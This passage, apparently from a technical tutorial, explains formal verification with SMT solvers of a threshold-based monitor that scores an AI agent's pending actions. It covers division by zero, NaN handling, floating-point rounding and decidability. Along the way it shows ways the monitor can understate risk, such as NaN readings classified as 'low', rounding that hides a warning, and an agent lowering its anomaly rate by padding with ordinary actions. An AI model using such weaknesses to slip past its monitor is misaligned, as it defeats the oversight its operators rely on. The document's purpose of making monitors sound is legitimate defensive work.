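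Division is the most common source of errors in these proofs. *Reals* (Tinelli, 2010), which defines real arithmetic for SMT solvers, makes division a total function that agrees with ordinary division when the divisor is not zero. When the divisor is zero, the result is still a number, but the definition doesn't restrict which one. *Arithmetic*, Microsoft's guide to Z3, calls such functions under-specified. SMT-COMP, the international competition for these solvers, explains that the solver can therefore choose the value.

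Take again an anomaly rate that the monitor computes by division. At the start of a session there are no recent actions, so both counts are zero and Python raises an exception. An engineer who writes a as `(/ unusual recent)` in the formula and leaves out the exception can get three different results:

- The totality query returns *unsat*. The solver has to give 0/0 some value, every value leads to a score, and every score leads to a level.
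- The bound query may return *sat* with, say, 0/0 = 7. The number 7 will never appear in the running monitor, although the solver has found an input that causes a real failure.
- If the engineer responds by asserting that a lies between 0 and 1, the bound query returns *unsat* as well. The solver can still set 0/0 to 0.5, but no permitted value breaks the bound.

The third result is the worst, because both proofs succeed and the monitor still crashes on the first action of every session. The remedy is to give the exception its own branch, ahead of the levels:

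```
(define-fun out () Outcome
  (ite (= recent 0.0) failed
  (ite (>= s 0.7) high
  (ite (>= s 0.4) medium low))))
(assert (= out failed))
(check-sat)
```

This returns *sat* with `recent` equal to 0, which is the actual fault. Microsoft also recommends wrapping each division in an if-then-else, and suggests that users give division by zero whatever value they like, but for verification it has to be the value the program uses. If the code sets `a` to 0 when there are no recent actions, the formula should do the same.

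The result of division by zero depends on the number type. Barrett (2017), in *QF_BV and division by zero*, announced that unsigned bit-vector division by zero returns a value with every bit set to 1, the largest the type can hold. In an 8-bit encoding, 0/0 is therefore 255. A proof over bit-vectors can succeed or fail because of that value, even though Python raises an exception instead of returning it.

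Unconstrained division also affects what solvers can decide. *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) treats x/0 as a function that the formula can define freely. Two conditions over all x make this function round x down to an integer. A formula can then require a variable to be an integer, and no algorithm can decide every problem about integers with addition and multiplication. Queries for a monitor contain no conditions over all x, so this construction does not apply to them. Using a separate case for each list length also avoids the problem, because each case then divides only by a constant. These real-number queries cannot reveal NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, because real numbers have no counterpart to it.

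### Partition

A partition puts every input into exactly one level. With H, M and L for the conditions that define high, medium and low, the property has two halves:

∀x (A(x) → H(x) ∨ M(x) ∨ L(x)), so there is no gap;

∀x (A(x) → ¬(H(x) ∧ M(x)) ∧ ¬(H(x) ∧ L(x)) ∧ ¬(M(x) ∧ L(x))), so there is no overlap.

Each half has its own query. The `push` and `pop` commands below remove the gap assertion before the solver looks for an overlap.

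```
(define-fun H () Bool (>= s 0.7))
(define-fun M () Bool (and (>= s 0.4) (< s 0.7)))
(define-fun L () Bool (< s 0.4))
(push 1)
(assert (not (or H M L)))
(check-sat)
(pop 1)
(assert (or (and H M) (and H L) (and M L)))
(check-sat)
```

Both queries return *unsat*. If the programmer writes medium as "above 0.4" instead of "at least 0.4", the gap query returns *sat*, for example with p = 0.8, r = 0 and a = 0. The score is then 0.4, which is neither low nor medium. If the programmer instead writes the upper limit of medium as "at most 0.7", the overlap query returns *sat* with p = 0.8, r = 1 and a = 0. The score is then 0.7, which is both medium and high.

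Real inputs might regularly produce these exact scores, because many detectors give round numbers. For example, a suspicion score of 80 in *PreAct-Bench* is exactly p = 0.8.

The effect of a gap or overlap depends on how the code uses the conditions. Three separate `if` statements would assign no level at the gap and two levels at the overlap. A chain of `if`, `elif` and `else` gives every input that reaches it exactly one level, whatever the thresholds are. If the middle branch tests for "above 0.4" instead of "at least 0.4", a score of 0.4 falls through to `else` and is classified as low. A partition proof about the chain's result would still succeed. To detect the mistake, the engineer has to compare the result with a separately written definition of each level, for instance by searching for an input where s is at least 0.4 and below 0.7 but the result is not medium.

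A chain can also have a branch that never runs. If the programmer tests for s ≥ 0.4 before s ≥ 0.7, every score that should be rated high is rated medium. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) calls such a rule masked, because a rule of higher priority covers every case in which it could apply. The query `(assert (= out high))` tests for this. Here *unsat* indicates a fault, because it means that no input can get a high level.

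Calvanese and colleagues study decision tables, in which each row is a rule with conditions and a result. Companies use these tables for decisions such as grading loans, and a monitor's levels fit the same format. In the standard that Calvanese and colleagues formalise, whoever writes a table declares a policy for inputs that match several rows. Under "unique", no input may match more than one row; under "any", all matching rows must give the same result; and under "first" or "priority", the highest-ranked matching row determines the result. The policy therefore determines whether an overlap is an error, and a partition query is the right test only for "unique".

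They also caution that general solvers such as Z3 answer yes or no without listing the missing or overlapping rules. A solver can return a counterexample, but only a single point. For the gap in the example monitor, it might return p = 0.8 without showing that every input scoring 0.4 has the same problem. Their algorithms treat each row as a box in a space with one dimension per column, and compute all the uncovered regions and sets of overlapping rules. On tables of about 1,500 rules and seven columns, derived from loan data, this took 18 seconds for missing rules and 31 seconds for overlaps. The method requires each condition to compare one column with fixed values. It would work on a table with the score s as a column, but not on conditions over p, r and a, because the line 0.5p + 0.2a = 0.4 is not the edge of such a box.

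Passing the check for one half of the partition property gives no reason to expect the other half to pass. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses eight rules to judge a language model's replies, then trains another model on the judgments. A language model first records the prompt's topic, from a list of ten, and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is a refusal. The rules turn this record into one of five verdicts, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". The eight rules form 28 pairs. Three pairs have rules that give the same verdict, and Z3 showed that no record can match both rules in any of the other 25.

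That check guards against rules that give the same refusal both verdicts. One rule treats a refusal as justified if the topic is self-harm and the reply points to sources of help. Another treats a refusal as unjustified if the topic is sensitive but the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing and does not ask for a method. The first rule contains an exception for such prompts. If someone deleted it, both rules could apply to a refusal that gives a helpline number in reply to a student's question about self-harm, and the solver would return a record that gets both verdicts.

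However, 476 of the 5,120 possible records match none of the eight rules. The published conditions show that 384 of these have the topic "out of scope", which covers subjects such as gambling. On that topic, a reply gets a verdict only if it neither refuses nor gives useful information. The other 92 are plain questions on sensitive topics, with no framing and no request for a method or steps. Lyu and Rahmani's system abstains in these cases and leaves the reply out of the training data. Only five of their initial 481 pairs of replies contained an uncovered one. A monitor must decide whether the agent's pending action runs, so it needs a defined response to inputs without a level, such as blocking the action until a person has looked at it.

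### Monotonicity

A monotone monitor never lowers its level when the evidence gets worse. This is a claim about two inputs, x and x′:

∀x, x′ (A(x) ∧ A(x′) ∧ x ≤ x′ → level(x) ≤ level(x′)).

Here x ≤ x′ means that every signal in x′ is at least as high as the same signal in x. The query needs two copies of each variable, and the solver searches for a pair x ≤ x′ in which x′ has a lower level than x. Levels are numbers from 0 (low) to 2 (high).

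```
(define-fun score ((p Real) (r Real) (a Real)) Real
  (+ (* 0.5 p) (* 0.3 r) (* 0.2 a)))
(define-fun level ((s Real)) Int
  (ite (>= s 0.7) 2 (ite (>= s 0.4) 1 0)))
(declare-const p1 Real) (declare-const p2 Real)
(declare-const r1 Real) (declare-const r2 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real) (declare-const a2 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 p1 p2 1.0) (<= 0.0 a1 a2 1.0)))
(assert (or (= r1 0.0) (= r1 1.0)))
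(assert (or (= r2 0.0) (= r2 1.0)))
(assert (<= r1 r2))
(assert (< (level (score p2 r2 a2)) (level (score p1 r1 a1))))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *unsat*. The difference between the two scores is 0.5(p2 − p1) + 0.3(r2 − r1) + 0.2(a2 − a1), and none of its terms can be negative, so the second score is at least as high as the first. The level never falls as the score rises, so the second level is at least as high too. In a larger monitor, the engineer can write a separate query for each signal, raising that signal and keeping the others equal. Each query then has fewer variables, and proving them all is enough because any worsening of several signals is a series of such steps.

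Monotonicity can fail while the other three properties hold. Suppose a programmer adds a line at the top that returns "medium" immediately when p ≥ 0.9, to save time when the detector is nearly certain. The detector's share of the score is then between 0.45 and 0.5, which is medium, so the shortcut seems reasonable. Every input still gets exactly one level. But with the rule flag up and a = 0, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the level from high to medium, even though the detector's warning is stronger. Someone testing a single input would notice the error only if they had worked out the right level in advance, but anyone comparing these two inputs would see it.

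Regulated risk scoring has the same requirement. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) concerns scores computed from a series of exposures over time, and admits a component only if it is provably monotone in every individual input. Monotonicity in a summary of the inputs is not enough, because increasing one exposure could still improve the score.

The example monitor has this weakness. Its score is monotone in the anomaly rate a, but a is calculated from individual actions. Take a command with p = 0.6 and the rule flag up. If 5 of the agent's last 10 actions were unusual, a is 0.5, the score is 0.7 and the level is high. If the agent then performs 10 ordinary actions before proposing the same command, a falls to 0.25, the score to 0.65 and the level to medium, even though the 5 unusual actions still happened. The proof over p, r and a remains correct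 because it treats a as an input and does not cover the division that produces it. A query over individual actions would expose this effect, and the designers could then decide whether padding should be able to lower the level.

### A risk evaluator with 302 queries

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, proved all four kinds of property for a larger set of rules. Their program rates how exposed a software project is to known attacks on AI systems, taken from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the mitigations against each by the research organisation MITRE. The program examines a project's files rather than a running agent, so it is not a monitor, but it too turns scores into levels.

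A human assessor first gives each of the project's security controls a whole-number score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Examples of controls are rate limits on the project's interface and fixed versions of the software it depends on. The evaluation used 15 of the 62 controls, the ones that leave traces in a public code repository.

The program then computes each mitigation's strength from two groups of controls. Mandatory controls cannot replace one another, so the score for that group is its lowest control score. Compensating controls are alternatives, so the score for that group is its highest control score. An empty group scores 3. The mitigation's strength is the lower of the two group scores. For example, if the mandatory controls score 2 and 3 and the compensating controls score 0 and 1, the strength is min(2, 1) = 1.

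Finally, each attack technique gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the attack is easiest to carry out. Some mitigations are core for a technique, because they block something the attack needs, and others are optional. Four conditions, or predicates, define the levels:

- Level 3: some core mitigation has strength 0.
- Level 2: every core mitigation has at least 1, and either some core mitigation has exactly 1 or some optional one has 0.
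- Level 1: every core mitigation has at least 2, and either some core mitigation has exactly 2 or some optional one has exactly 1.
- Level 0: every core mitigation has 3, and every optional one has at least 2.

The program tests them in this order and returns the first level whose predicate holds. Huang and colleagues gave an SMT solver the negation of each required property, with every score limited to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The rule base had 54 techniques and 32 mitigations.

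| Property | What a counterexample would be | Queries | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | a mitigation strength or feasibility level outside 0 to 3 | 86 | 0 |
| Totality | scores for which no predicate holds | 54 | 0 |
| Ordered consistency | a returned level whose predicate is false, or a higher level whose predicate is true | 108 | 0 |
| Monotonicity | stronger controls but a higher feasibility level | 54 | 0 |

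The 302 queries come from a few templates. Boundedness needs one query for each mitigation and each technique, ordered consistency needs two for each technique, and totality and monotonicity need one each. The total depends mostly on the size of the catalogue, so the 302 successes are not all independent evidence.

The four predicates lack the partition property, so ordered consistency takes its place. For example, a technique might have core mitigations that all score at least 2, with one at exactly 2, and an optional mitigation at 0. The predicate for level 2 holds because every core mitigation scores at least 1 and an optional one scores 0. The predicate for level 1 also holds because every core mitigation scores at least 2 and one scores exactly 2. Levels 3 and 0 do not apply, since level 3 needs a core mitigation at 0 and level 0 needs every core mitigation at 3. The program returns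 2 only because it tests level 2 before level 1. An overlap query on the raw predicates would therefore return *sat*, although ordered evaluation always returns a single level.

Monotonicity also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a technique has one core mitigation at 2 and one optional mitigation at 0, and a programmer reverses the order so that the program tests level 0 first. The program then returns level 1. If the project strengthens the core mitigation from 2 to 3, the predicate for level 1 stops holding, because no core mitigation is at exactly 2 and the optional one is at 0. The predicate for level 2 still holds, so the program returns 2, which rates the attack as easier even though the defence has improved. Both the consistency query and the monotonicity query would find this case.

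### Whether such results are true by construction

A sceptic could say that the 302 queries could not have failed. The minimum or maximum of several numbers from 0 to 3 also lies in that range, so the bounds hold. Totality follows from checking the predicates in order. If some core mitigation is at 0, the level is 3. If not, and some core mitigation is at 1 or some optional one is at 0, the level is 2. Otherwise, every core mitigation is at least at 2 and every optional one at least at 1, so the level is 1 if some core mitigation is at 2 or some optional one is at 1, and 0 if not.

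Monotonicity follows from the same series of questions. Strengthening a control can never lower a minimum or a maximum, so it never weakens a mitigation. Stronger mitigations can only move a technique further down the series. Ordered consistency restates how the program picks a level. These arguments cover every technique, including any that ATLAS adds later.

The objection is correct about the rules as they stand. It would be weaker if a query had ever failed and revealed a mistake, but Huang and colleagues report no such case. The solver does add a check on the compiled rules, whereas the hand argument covers only the predicates as intended. A program generates the compiled rules from the catalogue and manually maintained tables, and a mistake in that program could affect just one of the 54 techniques.

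A better reason for running the queries is that they can catch mistakes in later edits. In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, any change to the policy triggers recompilation and a rerun of all the queries. Suppose an editor decides that a missing optional mitigation should no longer raise a technique to level 2, and deletes "or some optional one has 0" from that level's predicate. Some techniques would then have no level, rather than falling to level 1 as one would expect. For example, if every core mitigation is at 3 and a single optional one is at 0, the predicate for level 1 fails because it requires a core mitigation at exactly 2 or an optional one at exactly 1. Level 0 fails too. The totality query would return these scores as a counterexample.

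There is good evidence that careful people miss faults like this. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw used a tool to apply similar checks to the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft. Two teams had already reviewed the document, one of them the engineers who maintained the software. In 36 tables of conditions, the tool found 17 real gaps. Three of these arose because a revision increased the number of steering phases from three to four and nobody updated some of the tables. In other tables, with 700 rows in all, the tool found 57 overlaps, although a few of them probably involved events that cannot happen. All the checks took about four minutes on a workstation of the time.

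All 17 errors in the condition tables were gaps rather than overlaps. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can spot an overlap from the table alone, but has to know every value a variable can take to notice a gap. Those values were listed elsewhere in the document or not at all. A solver needs them too, so the engineer has to declare them all, and the declaration can go out of date.

For a monitor with one weighted sum and two thresholds, the queries prove little that a careful reader could not see. They become worthwhile when there are many rules, when a program generates them, or when several people edit them. In each case, the practical benefit comes from rerunning the queries after every change.

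Repeated runs still cover only the four properties, and a useless evaluator can have all of them. A program that gave every project level 3 would be bounded, total, consistent and monotone. Huang and colleagues came close to this in an experiment when they made every control mandatory, which leaves a mitigation only as strong as its weakest control. All 54 techniques came out at level 3 for all five projects they examined, and stayed there after eight of the controls were raised to the maximum. With the original rules, the same improvement moved seven techniques of one project, KServe, from level 1 to level 0. The modified rules also consist of minimums, so the hand arguments for all four properties still apply. Huang and colleagues found the problem by running the program on real projects, and they recommend a trial of this kind to check whether nearly everything lands in the top or bottom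 level.

The proofs also take the input scores as given. To see how far the scores depend on the assessor, Huang and colleagues had two people score the 15 controls for two projects from the same files. The assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one point in 11 of the other 12. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. A 0 matters most because, if the control is mandatory for a core mitigation, it puts the technique at level 3 whatever else the project does. For KServe's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2, a difference that alone could separate level 3 from level 1 where other mitigations are strong. The solver has proved that the program treats both sets of scores correctly, but the proof does not show which assessor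 was right.

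## Rounding, missing values and non-linear functions

The queries about the example monitor have all used the solver's exact `Real` type. Microsoft warns Z3 users not to confuse this type with the floating-point numbers in ordinary programs. A deployed monitor usually computes its score in double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, and rounds after each operation. A solver can therefore prove a property for real numbers that does not hold for the program.

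### Rounding at a threshold

According to *Floating Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, Python stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number, and 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The stored 0.2 is also slightly too large, and the stored 0.3 is slightly too small. The exact sum of the stored 0.1 and 0.2 lies halfway between two neighbouring doubles, and the rule for ties rounds it to the upper one.

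Suppose a monitor adds 0.1 for an unfamiliar network address and 0.2 for an unusual hour, and raises an alarm when the total is above 0.3. A solver using real arithmetic proves that these two signals alone never raise the alarm, but in Python they always do, because floating-point rounding makes 0.1 + 0.2 slightly greater than 0.3.

In the example monitor, rounding can also hide a warning. A command with the rule flag up and p = 0.1, from an agent with 5 unusual actions in its last 20 (a = 0.25), has the terms 0.05, 0.3 and 0.05. Their exact sum is 0.4, which is medium, but Python adds them from left to right and gets 0.39999999999999997, which is low. Adding the two small terms first gives 0.4 in Python. A solver working with reals would still prove that the level is at least medium whenever the flag is up, p ≥ 0.1 and a ≥ 0.25.

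Monotonicity still holds after rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so raising a signal cannot lower the computed score. The computed score is therefore largest at p = r = a = 1, where it equals exactly 1. Other weights can give a maximum below 1. With ten signals of weight 0.1 each, adding the terms one at a time gives at most 0.9999999999999999, so a rule that requires a score of 1 would never fire.

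*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) sorts its conditions in a similar way. It proves over the reals that a system for automated research stays within a statistical budget. Three of the four conditions concern which functions run and what data they can access, so rounding cannot affect them. Only the budget needs a separate proof about floating-point arithmetic. Proofs about neural networks face the same rounding problem on a larger scale, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues.

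### Missing values

Floating-point arithmetic also has NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as infinity minus infinity. Many data libraries also use it to mark a missing reading. Every ordering or equality test involving NaN is false, including NaN == NaN, and any sum that includes NaN is NaN.

If the detector returns NaN, the score s is NaN even when the rule flag is set. A chain that tests s ≥ 0.7, then s ≥ 0.4, and otherwise returns "low" will then return "low", the least suspicious level, because both comparisons with NaN are false.

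The function `level` escapes this because its check raises an exception unless `0 <= p <= 1` is true. A programmer might easily write the check the other way round:

```python
if p < 0 or p > 1 or a < 0 or a > 1:
    raise ValueError
```

Over the reals the two checks are equivalent, and a solver would prove it. But if p is NaN, the second check raises nothing. Clamping p to [0, 1] instead of checking it is no safer. In Python, `max(0.0, min(p, 1.0))` turns NaN into 0, while `max(0.0, min(1.0, p))` turns it into 1, because `min` and `max` return their first argument unless the second compares as smaller or larger, respectively, and any such comparison with NaN is false.

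There is some evidence, from a small sample, that programmers overlook NaN. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026) added floating-point support to a verifier for Scala programs and tried it on 103 functions from public code. None of the nine functions that compared floating-point numbers handled NaN properly, and two of them returned an ordinary-looking result for a NaN input.

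Finite inputs can still produce NaN during a computation, so rejecting NaN at the input is not always enough. Gilot and colleagues checked a function from the data-processing framework Apache Spark. One step of the function computes e^(2 × label × prediction). For a huge label, 2 × label overflows to infinity, and multiplying infinity by a prediction of 0 gives NaN. Multiplying label by prediction first avoids the problem.

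### Encoding the rounded arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to give the solver the program's own arithmetic. Tinelli and Brain (2014), in *FloatingPoint*, define a theory of floating-point numbers for SMT solvers, with infinities, NaN and five rounding modes. `RNE`, which rounds to the nearest number and breaks ties towards an even last digit, matches Python. This query repeats the claim about p ≥ 0.1 and a ≥ 0.25 with the flag up:

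```
(declare-const p Float64)
(declare-const a Float64)
(define-fun k ((x Real)) Float64 ((_ to_fp 11 53) RNE x))
(define-fun s1 () Float64 (fp.mul RNE (k 0.5) p))
(define-fun s2 () Float64 (fp.add RNE s1 (k 0.3)))
(define-fun s3 () Float64 (fp.add RNE s2 (fp.mul RNE (k 0.2) a)))
(assert (fp.leq (k 0.1) p (k 1.0)))
(assert (fp.leq (k 0.25) a (k 1.0)))
(assert (fp.lt s3 (k 0.4)))
(check-sat)
```

The function `k` converts a decimal constant to the nearest double. The query is *sat*, for instance with p = 0.1 and a = 0.25, but the same query over the reals is *unsat*.

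The encoding can introduce errors of its own. In SMT-LIB, plain `=` treats NaN as equal to itself, so a program's `==` must be encoded as `fp.eq`. The result of `fp.to_real` is unspecified for NaN, so the solver may assign it any real number. If an encoding converts its inputs to reals and then assumes they lie between 0 and 1, it no longer distinguishes NaN readings from valid ones. The encoding must also perform additions in the same order as the code.

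*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (Vinayakumar, 2026) gives an extreme case of the last point. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the products. A compiler can apply a common scale either to every number beforehand or once at the end. The two versions are equal over the reals, but on one pair of 32-number lists, one returned infinity and the other about 3.34 × 10^38, because a running total overflowed before later negative terms could reduce it.

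Floating-point queries can be very slow. Vinayakumar found a way to express the comparison of the two versions exactly in linear integer arithmetic, and then measured how long solvers took to prove the same claims in each form. Besides Z3, the solvers were cvc5 and Bitwuzla. The times are in seconds:

| Numbers in each list | Integers, cvc5 | Floating point, cvc5 | Floating point, Bitwuzla | Floating point, Z3 |
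|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | stopped at 3,600 | 14.1 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 0.89 | stopped at 3,600 | 499 | not measured |
| 8 | 4.78 | not measured | at least 69,238 | not measured |

The last Bitwuzla figure is more than 19 hours. The comparison is with integers rather than reals, and the integer times are elapsed time while the others are processor time, but neither difference could explain gaps this large. Floating-point solving is slow partly because many tools expand floating-point operations into individual bits. According to *ESBMC*, one 64-bit addition expanded this way becomes thousands of clauses.

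Solving time is also hard to predict. Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, timed a query about scaling a rectangle. Z3 took 9.37 seconds and Bitwuzla took 0.25. They then simplified two multiplications by zero in the query, which made Z3 22% faster and Bitwuzla 40% slower. In their tests, simplifying a query slowed Z3 by a factor of up to 33.4.

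Solvers can still often handle ordinary code. The functions that Gilot and colleagues collected produced 1,600 queries, and for 1,596 of them at least one of three solvers found an answer within two minutes. Bitwuzla was the fastest on queries it could read, but it failed with an error on 1,107, probably because it doesn't support integers or declared data types such as `Outcome`. An engineer can work around this by numbering the outcomes with a short bit-vector. Solvers can probably handle a score with three inputs and two additions, but they may not be able to handle a long sum over an agent's history.

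Some claims do not depend on what the floating-point operations compute. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, verify C code that a compiler generates from NASA's high-level descriptions of monitors. By default, their tool represents each floating-point operation as an uninterpreted function. If the description and the C code apply the same operations to the same values in the same order, their results must be equal, whatever the operations compute. The proof therefore takes little computation, but this encoding is not enough to prove that a score stays below 1.

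### Changing the program or adding a margin

If the programmer can change the monitor, using scaled integers avoids most of the difficulty. The whole-percentage version of the score, 5p + 3r + 2a, needs no rounding, so the formula and the program use the same arithmetic.

The conversion to integers still needs care. In Python, `int(0.29 * 100)` is 28, because the product is slightly below 29 and `int` drops the fraction. Python raises an exception when converting NaN to an integer, but Scala returns 0, which would again make a broken reading look harmless.

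In languages with fixed-width integers, the encoding should use bit-vectors so that the solver can find overflows. Gilot and colleagues found an overflow in the code of an online chess platform. A player's accuracy, which should be between 0 and 100 percent, could be negative because 100 times the number of correct moves could exceed the 32-bit range.

The encoding must also use the same fixed-point scale as the code. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example of a small network whose output must be at least 2.7. The output meets this bound in real arithmetic (2.745) but falls below it when the program keeps only six binary digits after the point (2.6867).

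If the code has to stay in floating point, an engineer can keep the fast real-number query and add a margin for error. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) recommends proving a property over the reals first and then adding explicit bounds on the rounding error. In the example monitor, each product and sum is off by at most about 6 × 10^−17, and the total error, including the error in the stored weights and thresholds, is below 10^−15. The engineer therefore adds a free input e between −10^−15 and 10^−15 to the formula and compares s + e, instead of s, with the thresholds.

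With the margin, the solver still proves that the level is at least medium when the flag is up, p ≥ 0.1 and a ≥ 0.26. At a = 0.25 it correctly reports a counterexample. It also reports a false counterexample at p = 0.8 with the flag up and a = 0, where the program returns "high", because the formula allows an error that never occurs at that point. The monotonicity check fails for the same reason, since the formula allows two nearly equal scores to have opposite errors. A margin works for claims about values away from the thresholds, but detectors that give round numbers often output values exactly equal to them.

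*Approximate Translation from Floating-Point to Real-Interval Arithmetic* (2021) automates the idea by replacing each floating-point value with an interval of reals and treating NaN separately. The intervals contain every possible rounded result, so an *unsat* result also holds for the floating-point program. A counterexample, however, may be one that the program cannot produce.

Every real-number method needs a NaN check. The check should accept a reading only if `0 <= p <= 1` is true, or call `math.isfinite` first. After that, every term in the weighted sum is between 0 and 1, so no NaN can arise. For a small monitor, this check followed by integer arithmetic is probably the best choice. If nobody may change the code, the alternative is the floating-point theory.

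### Which kinds of arithmetic are decidable

The operations in a monitor's score determine whether the monitor's queries are decidable, meaning that a correct solver with enough time always reaches an answer.

| Arithmetic | Possible use in a monitor | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, over reals or integers | a weighted sum | yes, and usually fast |
| Polynomials over the reals | the product of two scores | yes, but very costly in the worst case |
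| Polynomials over the integers | the product of two unlimited counters | no |
| Reals with e^x | a sigmoid | yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Reals with sine | a daily cycle | no |
| Floating point | the deployed code | yes, because there are finitely many values |

Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for polynomials over the reals, and *Undecidable problems* (2012) explains how adding other functions affects decidability. A procedure that always finishes in theory may still be too slow to be useful in practice. Microsoft calls non-linear real arithmetic "very expensive" and says that Z3 may return *unknown* or run forever on it, and neither outcome counts as a pass.

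Polynomial arithmetic over the integers is undecidable, so no method can solve every problem, but Z3 solves many of them. A monitor's integers are also usually bounded. If two counters each stay below 1,000, for example, a solver could in principle try every combination.

Tarski's exponential function problem is whether the theory of the reals with e^x is decidable, and it appears to be still open. In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns how exponentials of different numbers can be related, is true. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) points out that their algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it finishes, and that any answer it gives is correct regardless. In March 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro gave another route to the same result in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential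 field*, also assuming the conjecture. No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since.

Verifying a monitor with a single sigmoid doesn't depend on this problem. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) describes an existing procedure that doesn't rely on the conjecture. It works for formulas that apply a function such as e^x to just one variable and otherwise use polynomials.

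### Linear approximations and delta-complete solvers

Z3 handles products partly by incremental linearisation, which replaces a product with a new variable and adds linear facts about it as needed. Suppose the claim is that p + a > 1.4 whenever pa ≥ 0.5. The solver writes w for pa and looks for values with w ≥ 0.5 and p + a ≤ 1.4. At first nothing connects w with p and a, so it may propose p = 0.7, a = 0.7 and w = 0.5. The true product is 0.49, and the solver adds facts that exclude the false one:

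- If p and a are both at most 0.7, then w ≤ 0.49.
- If one is at most 0.7 and the other at least 0.7, then (p − 0.7)(a − 0.7) ≤ 0, which expands to w ≤ 0.7(p + a) − 0.49.

In the second case, p + a ≤ 1.4 gives w ≤ 0.49 again. If both values are above 0.7, their sum is above 1.4. Every case contradicts the query, so the solver returns *unsat* using only linear arithmetic. When a claim is barely true, the solver may keep adding facts and never finish. The method also works for e^x, whose graph lies above each of its tangent lines and, between any two points, below the line joining them.

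Another approach is to accept a small, stated inaccuracy. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a procedure that takes a formula and a positive number δ. The procedure shows either that the formula has no solution or that a weakened version has one, with each condition loosened by up to δ. For example, f(x) ≥ 0 becomes f(x) ≥ −δ. The solver dReal implements this for many non-linear functions and returns *unsat* or *δ-sat*, with δ set by the user.

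Here *unsat* has its usual meaning and proves the property over the reals. *δ-sat* means only that some values come within δ of breaking the property, and they might not actually break it. The solver may return either answer when the original formula has no solution but the weakened one does.

Suppose the example monitor's detector produces a number z and converts it to p with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Its designer believes that a high level requires the rule flag. Over the reals, this is now true, because the only exception over p and a was p = a = 1, and σ(z) never reaches 1. The query is whether, with r = 0, 0.5σ(z) + 0.2a − 0.7 ≥ 0 for some z between −10 and 10. The left side is at most about −0.00002, so dReal may return *δ-sat* with z = 10 and a = 1 when δ = 0.001, but must return *unsat* when δ = 0.000001.

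A *δ-sat* result is still worth investigating, because a near miss over the reals can be an actual failure in the program. If z can reach 40, double precision rounds σ(z) to exactly 1. The score with a = 1 is then 0.7, and the level is high without the flag.

Some true properties hold with no margin, and for those no δ is small enough to guarantee a proof. The example score s reaches its maximum of 1 when all three signals are 1. The query s > 1 therefore has no solution, but its weakened form has one for every positive δ, so dReal may return *δ-sat* however small δ is.

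### Removing a sigmoid, and why softmax is harder

Checking most claims about the scoring code does not require encoding the sigmoid, because a free input p between 0 and 1 covers every value the sigmoid could produce. The sigmoid matters when the property involves the pre-activation z or when several scores depend on the same z.

If the code only compares p with a threshold, the engineer can move the comparison to the other side of the sigmoid:

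σ(z) > 0.7 ⟺ 1 + e^−z < 1/0.7 ⟺ e^−z < 0.3/0.7 ⟺ z > ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847298.

The exponential has gone, leaving a linear condition on z. The constant is irrational, so the formula brackets it between two fractions:

```
(declare-const z Real)
(declare-const above Bool)
(assert (=> (>= z 0.8473) above))
(assert (=> (<= z 0.8472) (not above)))
```

The variable `above` stands for p > 0.7. When z lies between the two fractions, the solver may set `above` to true or false, so an *unsat* result holds whichever value is correct. A counterexample inside this bracket may be false, and tighter fractions will then show whether it is real. The bracket also allows for rounding in the program's own sigmoid, since p differs from 0.7 by more than 10^−7 at both ends. It does not cover exceptions, such as the overflow error Python raises when `math.exp(-z)` is called directly at z = −1000. A programmer can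 avoid both the rounding and the overflow by dropping the sigmoid and comparing z with 0.8473.

In the example monitor, p is only part of the score, so the constant depends on the other signals. With the flag up and a = 0, the level is high when p ≥ 0.8, or z ≥ ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386. If a is the share of unusual actions among exactly 20, it has 21 possible values. Combined with the two values of r, this gives 42 cases, each with either its own constant or a fixed answer. Listing cases this way doesn't work if a can vary continuously. Sena and colleagues replace non-linear functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables, which solvers can handle as a series of cases.

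Softmax extends the sigmoid to several classes. It turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of all of them. The first class gets a probability above 0.7 exactly when

e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) + … + e^(zₙ − z₁) < 3/7.

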